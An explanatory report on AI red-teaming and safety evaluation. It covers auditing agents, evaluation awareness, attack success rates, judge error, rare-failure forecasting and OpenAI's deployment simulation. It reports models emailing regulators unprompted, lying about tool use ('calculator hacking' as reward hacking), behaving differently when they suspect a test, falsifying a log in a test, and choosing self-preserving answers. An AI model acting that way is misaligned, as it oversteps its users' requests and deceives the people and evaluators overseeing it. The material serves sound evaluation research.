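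Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It also says that AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

### Making the scenarios believable

An audit is less informative if the target recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Many small habits in the early auditor's messages revealed the test. It used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. On Claude models, the two changes together cut evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, though Anthropic could count only the cases in which the target stated its suspicion.

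Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used a stricter test. They showed a copy of the target model one conversation from an audit and one from real use, and asked it which looked more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1% of the time. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time.

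To improve this, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the target criticised the drafts, the auditor revised them, and the copy picked the most believable one. The audits then won 26% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.6 and 6% with GPT-5.5, which was better but still left a large gap. The method also gives the target some influence over its own test. The researchers saw no sign that the models exploited this, but they didn't investigate it in depth.

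The more realistic audits turned up different failures, which shows that an artificial scenario can hide one problem and exaggerate another. In the ordinary audits, the auditor tended to state the harm openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the auditor placed the harm inside routine work, Sonnet was more likely to go along with it, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5, by contrast, sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps in the ordinary audits, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits lacked the extreme circumstances that had triggered those steps, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the available channels.

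Searching harder for failures can also make audits less realistic. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing for longer audits, with 235 auditor turns instead of 30, the worst branches showed more concerning behaviour but looked less like real use. They think the longer search is better for eliciting misbehaviour from current models, which rarely seem to change their behaviour to pass a test. If models start doing that more often, realistic scenarios will matter more.

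*ANCHOR* (2026) reports a much larger gain in drawing out harmful behaviour. Its developers gave the auditor extra training and connected it to agents that carry out real actions, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. On their scale for harm and risk, ANCHOR scored between 72.3 and 82.8 across the models they tested, while Petri scored between 13 and 56. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target, ANCHOR scored 82.1 and Petri scored 13.0. Petri did no better on Haiku after the developers gave it a stronger auditor model and ANCHOR's tasks and role-play instructions. They credit the remaining gap to the auditor's extra training and the design of the software around it, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

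An auditor with a higher score isn't always more useful. While developing Petri, Anthropic found that some auditors pushed the target into behaviour that was only interesting if it arose naturally. An auditor like ANCHOR seems better suited to finding out how much harm a determined attacker could cause, but a less forceful one is probably more useful for learning how the shop's agent would behave in ordinary use. For both kinds of auditor, *Audit tools of the trade* found that results can depend on the background material researchers provide, so it is risky to use those results to estimate how common a behaviour is.

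### Automated and human testing compared

Automation saves a lot of labour. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building an experiment on whether models rely on their written reasoning. Months later, they recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. The second time, they already knew which experiment they wanted, so the saving on a new idea is likely to be smaller.

Automated attacks can also succeed more often. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges in Crucible, an online environment for AI red-teaming. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. But the participants chose their own methods, and only 5.2% of them used automation. Those participants may have been more skilled than the rest or used automation on the challenges that suited it best, so automation itself probably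 doesn't explain the whole difference.

*The Attacker Moves Second* explains why human and automated attackers are hard to compare. Open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average, although a developer has more reason to worry about the best attackers. Software often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, so it can have a lower success rate per attempt even if it finds more weaknesses per hour. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that the most capable model attackers do about as well as experienced human red-teamers. Newer models may do better.

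Even half a million questions may not give broad coverage, because a generator tends to write about whatever was common in its training data. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with 2,598 that paid people had written to provoke chatbots. One version of their generator matched the people on both variety and success, but 36% of the human questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% of the generated ones. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches find different failures. People may be quicker to test how a chatbot copes with abuse, while a generator may be more likely to find an innocent question that gets an offensive answer.

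It is harder to say which approach is more original. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* notes that people often miss strings of text that look unnatural but work very well, and that software with access to the model's internals can find them. But Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and worked best when a person supplied the idea and the model produced variations. Bloom now automates some of that work. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* similarly recommends that people devise the initial strategy and software explore it systematically.

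People are still much better than models at working out what a result means. In some of Petri's early audits, models that came across wrongdoing in an invented company tried to report it to outsiders. An automated judge could count the attempts, but Anthropic's researchers suspected the models were partly playing a role in what they took for a story. To check, the researchers wrote new scenarios, including one in which the company was secretly dumping clean water into the ocean and its own documents said the water was safe. Some models still tried to report it, though less often than when the company had done harm.

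## What attack success rates and clean results show

About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded in the first of Gray Swan's two 2025 competitions, and about 3.2% in the second. Comparing these rates doesn't show how much agents improved, because the second competition also required attackers to hide what they had done, and it used different models, scenarios and participants. A clean result, in which a test finds no failures, is just as easy to misread.

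### When two rates can be compared

Suppose the furniture shop is choosing between two agents, one with a reported attack success rate of 5% and the other with 20%. The first isn't necessarily safer, because its vendor may have sent each fraudulent email once, while the second vendor sent each one fifty times and counted it as a success if any copy worked.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions from comparisons like this one. They give the analogy of a medical trial, where nobody would compare the two-year survival rate of patients on a new drug with the three-year rate of patients on the old one, however many patients took part. Likewise, two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both estimates are sound. In practice, testers have to count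 the same harm, allow the same number of attempts, use a judge that is equally accurate in both tests, and draw their attacks from the same population.

Much of the difficulty in comparing attack success rates comes from differences in the number of attempts. In one published comparison, a method that tries many sampling settings beat an established gradient-based attack by 89% to 31% on a Llama 2 model. The sampling method collected 392 answers to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The gradient-based attack refined its input over 500 steps but then collected only one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The published comparison reported both figures as attack success rates, although the 89% in effect measured how many requests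 succeeded at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each to see how much repetition alone can achieve. They used a high temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. This comparison is rough too, because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks may do no better than repeating the plain request many times.

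An attack success rate also depends on which requests are tested. The same 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which doesn't violate the developers' policies under any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not in two, and was borderline in seven. A model that answers all ten would look dangerous, even though most of its answers might be acceptable.

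A more recent comparison, described in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), avoids several of these problems. Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming, sent the same 1,849 prompts to six models, and a language model judged whether each answer was offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights are public, failed on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Judging errors probably don't explain the gap between 44% and 1%, but they could easily change which of the best two ranks first. Each prompt was also a single message. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as agents that write and run code, which could change the ranking.

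### Repeated attempts

If an email has a probability *p* of fooling the shop's agent each time, and the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

An email that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A developer could therefore report either 2% or 87% for the same email, depending on whether the rate is per try or per 100 tries.

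This formula applies to one email with a fixed probability of success, but a published rate is usually an average over many emails. If 100 emails each succeed 2% of the time, about 87 of them will work at least once when each is tried 100 times. If two of them always work and the others never do, the average is still 2%, but only those two will work, no matter how many times the tester tries.

Real sets of attacks fall between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each harmful request its own success probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts *N* is large, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where α is small if many requests have a success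 probability close to zero. If α is 0.5, a tester needs four times as many attempts to halve that share. A developer who published success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would let readers see how quickly the rate rises.

In some models it rises a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small models with public weights. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers.

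| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judged by single answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe. After 10,000 answers, they are ten percentage points apart.

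An attacker may not need thousands of tries, because rewording a request can help far more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of nearly every request, with no attempt to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective paraphrase. A developer who tested only the original wording, even many thousands of times, would probably have recorded a clean result.

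Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They shift the model's internal states to make it more likely to answer harmful requests, then sample from this altered model. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. If 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate for the original model is 20% divided by 2,000, or 0.01%. Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary samples would most likely contain no harmful answer. The method needs access to the weights, so the furniture shop couldn't use it on a model it rents.

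### When the judge is wrong

So far, the calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and that the agent fails in 1% of tests. In 10,000 tests there are 100 real failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless replies, which is 198. The judge therefore reports 288 failures, a rate of 2.88%, and more than two-thirds of the replies it flagged are harmless.

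Chouldechova and colleagues write this relationship as a formula. With *f* for the true failure rate, it is:

```
reported rate = recall × f + false positive rate × (1 − f)
              = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99
              = 0.0288
```

Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can solve this for *f*:

```
f = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)
  = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02)
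  = 0.01
```

The correction recovers the true rate of 1%, but it depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. The shop might estimate the false positive rate by having a clerk check 500 harmless replies. If the judge wrongly flags ten of them, the best estimate is 2%, but the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%. At 1%, the corrected failure rate is 2.1%. At 2.88%, every reported failure could be a false alarm, and above that the formula gives a negative number. When failures are this rare, the shop would do better to have the clerk read all 288 flagged replies. That removes the false alarms but still leaves out the ten failures the judge missed.

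A judge's errors can skew a comparison between two models, because the same judge can make different kinds of mistakes on each model's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models fail 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, yet on average it reports a failure rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other.

In one published jailbreaking study, changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. A judge that followed fixed rules reported attack success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT reported 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The researchers also noticed that both kinds of judge often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual but safe way of responding as harmful. The attack method can cause errors too. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense that may make the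 target model ramble, and judges sometimes count the rambling as success. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method, which few do.

Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 10,000 harmless answers to the same request. Judge error could therefore explain some of the increase that Angell and colleagues measured, but it can't explain all of it, at least if the judge was about equally accurate for every model. Only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's false positive rate on that model's answers can't have been much above one in 50,000, which is too low to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

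### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 10,000 emails picked at random from its ordinary correspondence, and the agent handles all of them correctly. The true failure rate *p* could be zero, but it could also be small enough for 10,000 tests to miss. To find out how large it could reasonably be, the shop can ask which value of *p* would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

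```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of runs of *n* tests would include at least one failure.

For the shop, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If the agent then handles 10 million similar emails, the clean result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million emails, the shop would need about 30 million clean tests, which is more than the number of emails it plans to handle. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that developers should expect to see behaviour in deployment that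 never appeared during development.

The bound assumes that the judge detects every failure. If its recall is 90%, the bound applies only to the failures it detects, and the bound on all failures rises to 3/(0.9 × *n*), or at most about 3,300 failures in 10 million emails. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the maximum is 6,000.

The tests also have to be independent, which a large total doesn't guarantee. If the shop runs 100 different emails 100 times each, it has 10,000 results but has sampled only 100 emails from its correspondence, so *n* is 100 for estimating how the agent handles unfamiliar emails. Even if every run is clean, up to 3% of the shop's correspondence could be emails that fool the agent every time. Rerunning the same emails after a repair doesn't give a fresh random sample either, so the shop needs new emails to apply the rule.

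### Why the rule fails for attackers

The rule of three is valid only if the tests and the future requests are random draws from the same pool. Red-teamers instead write the emails that seem most likely to fool the agent, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often the agent will fail in a normal week. The agent could fail 8% of the time in the test and almost never with ordinary customers.

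10,000 clean attacks may be stronger evidence than 10,000 clean customer emails, because each attack was a better attempt at causing a failure. But no formula converts that extra strength into an upper bound on the failure rate, because the bound would have to describe some population of attacks, and nobody knows what share of that population the red-teamers covered.

Attackers don't choose emails at random either. Suppose one possible email in a million fools the agent. The shop's 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss it, and 10 million ordinary emails would produce about ten failures. But a fraudster who finds that email will use it again and may post it online, where a thousand people could copy it and send it in one afternoon. The number of failures then depends much more on how soon somebody finds the email and how widely it spreads than on the original one-in-a-million probability.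 A test of GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's malicious queries might have looked reassuring until AISI found its universal jailbreak.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism red-teaming that looks for examples of bad behaviour without estimating how common it is. This use needs no representative sample, because one reproducible failure proves that the weakness exists. When the red team finds nothing, a description of its search is useful, but a percentage based on that search would be misleading.

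### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A clean result doesn't show how likely the agent was to fail. An email with a one-in-a-hundred chance of fooling the agent and one with a one-in-a-trillion chance both count as passes if the agent happens to answer correctly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead uses each test query's elicitation probability *p*, the probability that the query produces the behavior being tested for. For one exact answer, a developer can calculate *p* in a single run by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token of that answer, so even a probability of one in a million is easy to measure.

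Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, then estimate how high *p* will be for the most dangerous query in a much larger set:

1. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and estimate how rare each one is. In a set of 1,000 queries, for example, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score.
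3. They plot the logarithm of that rarity against the score and fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern is the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line nearly straight at the top end. They don't prove this, but they support it with the fit to their data and an analogy to how language models improve with more training.

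On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the score. Because the score is a logarithm of −ln *p*, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies −ln *p* by a fixed factor. Suppose that in the shop's tests the top one in 100 emails has a *p* of 10^−6, and the top one in 1,000 has a *p* of 10^−4. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value, and the forecast repeats that step:

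| Top query in | −ln *p* | Score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

If the shop had sent each of the 1,000 test emails once, it would almost certainly have seen no failure. Based on the forecast, it should expect the next 100,000 emails to include one that fools the agent about one time in 60. If the line remains straight out to a million emails, the worst of them would fool the agent 6.5% of the time.

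The worst query accounts for only part of the risk. If ten million emails each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, at least one almost certainly will, although none of them would interest an attacker. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, and the share of queries whose *p* exceeds a chosen threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

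For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological subjects. They measured the probability that the target model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

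The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which is larger than those figures suggest. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model too early. The forecasts were still too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

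One fixed sentence poorly represents all the ways a model could give harmful help. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of information. These forecasts were more accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In another test, they varied a model's standing instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, though a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in real work.

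All these experiments used versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024, and the forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. A popular service handles billions of queries, so its developer would have to extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

In later tests, Angell and colleagues used their own estimates of *p* to predict the worst risk among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. But they had split a single collection of paraphrases at random, so versions of the same question could appear both in the queries used to make the predictions and in the unseen ones. A developer can't assume that new customers' queries will resemble the test queries this closely.

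Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran a harder test. Using real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and made each forecast from only 44 prompts. All eleven forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each forecast was furthest off, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

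These figures make the method look worse than it usually is. Schwarzer and Niekum report the result for each model at its least favourable deployment size, and 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test set in the original study. When they used 5,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 50,000 on the same collection, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five measures they tried. The size and direction of the error changed with the measure and the number of prompts, so a developer can't assume that the forecast errs on the side of caution.

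Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to two assumptions, either of which may be false. The first is that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. The second is that the test set contains an example of the kind of query that causes the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on those hundred, changing how the line is fitted will not help.

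Their own solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts failed. The forecasts improved, but the models they checked gave no usable replies and mostly produced asterisks, which never begin with an offensive word. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three and left ordinary replies intact. So far they have tried it only on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

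Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same population, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and customers may find new uses for it. Even a small mismatch can matter. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart.

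Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release, which should represent ordinary customers' use better than attackers'. OpenAI's deployment simulation also starts from real conversations, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it, too, loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

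## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A developer with a popular service can use the huge number of messages customers have sent to its previous model as realistic test questions. In deployment simulation, OpenAI cuts off some of those conversations after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply, which the user never sees. The furniture shop could do something similar by giving a new version of its agent last month's emails and reading the replies without sending them.

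Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use, which a red team's success rate doesn't measure.

### From old conversations to a forecast

After software removes identifying information from recent traffic, the team picks user messages at random and keeps each conversation up to that point. The candidate model writes one reply to each. An automated auditor then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list. The team adds any new kinds to the list, then writes instructions for a judge on each item and freezes them. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.

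If OpenAI releases the model, the team samples its real conversations and compares the two rates, using the same judges for both so that the rates are comparable.

Each simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but the forecasts didn't improve meaningfully.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The judges looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as extremist propaganda, and dishonest acts, such as inventing a tool's output.

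The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. It left out conversations with attached files because its software couldn't process them. It also left out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. The furniture shop's agent would run through the API, so the study's rates may not apply to it.

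### Where the forecasts were right and wrong

Before a release, OpenAI tests models on difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether simulation was better than these prompts at predicting which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They could compare the two methods only on forbidden content. Where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

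Three of the six wrong predictions based on the prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so all three predictions were of no change. Including smaller changes narrows the gap to 20 correct predictions against 16, out of 27.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. These are five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
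|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools roughly tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across releases of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

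Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that simulation would beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The test didn't support this (p = 0.66). Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and its error on fabricated facts was enough to explain the difference.

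The simple forecast did well because many rates hardly moved. Simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model, which seems right. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't trust the simulation only for those.

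The team registered its forecasts twice. It filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team later found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Simulation failed the test with either number, but looked worse with the correct one. Simulation beat rate estimates based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected those estimates after seeing the results, so Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation.

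### Calculator hacking

Suppose a user asks for 17% of 2,340. The model types the calculation into its web browser tool, gets 397.8, and behaves as though it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the developer wanted. The arithmetic may be correct, but the user is misled about where the answer came from.

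Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated auditor found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the method to learn of it in advance. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

For GPT-5.4, the auditor found no new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind was probably rarer than about 0.003%. The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and one successful detection in GPT-5.1 can't establish that.

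Simulation did much worse at forecasting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, when it more than tripled.

The forecast could be wrong because the simulated environment differed from the real service or because people sent the new model different kinds of messages. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations sampled from its own real traffic. The model and the kind of conversation were the same as in real use, so any difference between the simulated and real replies had to come mainly from the environment. They then compared the second simulation with the original forecast, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations.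 Both used the same environment, so the difference came from the choice of conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live service's. They say they have since fixed this. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so improving the environment could make some forecasts worse.

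Replaying newer conversations might also help. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the standing instructions and other settings during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of that variation.

### Whether the model recognises a test

Real conversations also give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test than invented scenarios do. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to read each transcript and decide whether it came from a test. They also had monitors search the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test (one that checks for behaviour such as deception) and for metagaming, a broader category covering any reasoning about how somebody might score or watch the model's behaviour.

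| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

All three rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones. The separate copy labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests.

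The first measure shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it did so while answering. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The setup of the comparison also favoured simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. An unreleased model would continue from replies written by a different model and might detect the change in style.

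Invented tests can be less obvious. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not often express a firm belief that it was in a safety test.

### How awareness affects behaviour

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and behaving differently because of it. If models recognised tests but behaved the same anyway, developers would have little reason to worry.

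The most direct evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from changing its internal states. Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that misbehaviour increased only in some cases. Suppressing these patterns might also have made the model less suspicious of strange requests in general, so awareness of tests may not explain the whole effect.

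Researchers at AISI and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found a similar problem in models with public weights. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, they found that newer models mention being tested more often and that this inflates the models' measured safety. But awareness doesn't always make a model more careful. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect varied in size and direction between models.

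One reason could be that models interpret the tester's aim differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request if it interpreted the request as a test of its ability rather than its boundaries. The size of the gap depended on how the researchers had altered the model's internal states.

In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, one model reasoned that it was in a test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse to pour something. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour, and did so.

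In the same study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it showed awareness and in 39% of the others. Awareness may have made it more cautious, but the most blatantly dangerous tasks may also have looked most like tests, and the model might have refused those anyway. *SayDo* concludes that awareness did not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

Awareness that a model doesn't write down is even harder to study. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of awareness in the internal states of every model it examined, and those signs didn't reliably match what the models wrote. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which tested 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of awareness they measured.

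OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces how such reasoning developed in o3, an earlier OpenAI model. During capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

In one of these tests, the model has a strong incentive to falsify a log. Between the end of capabilities training and release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

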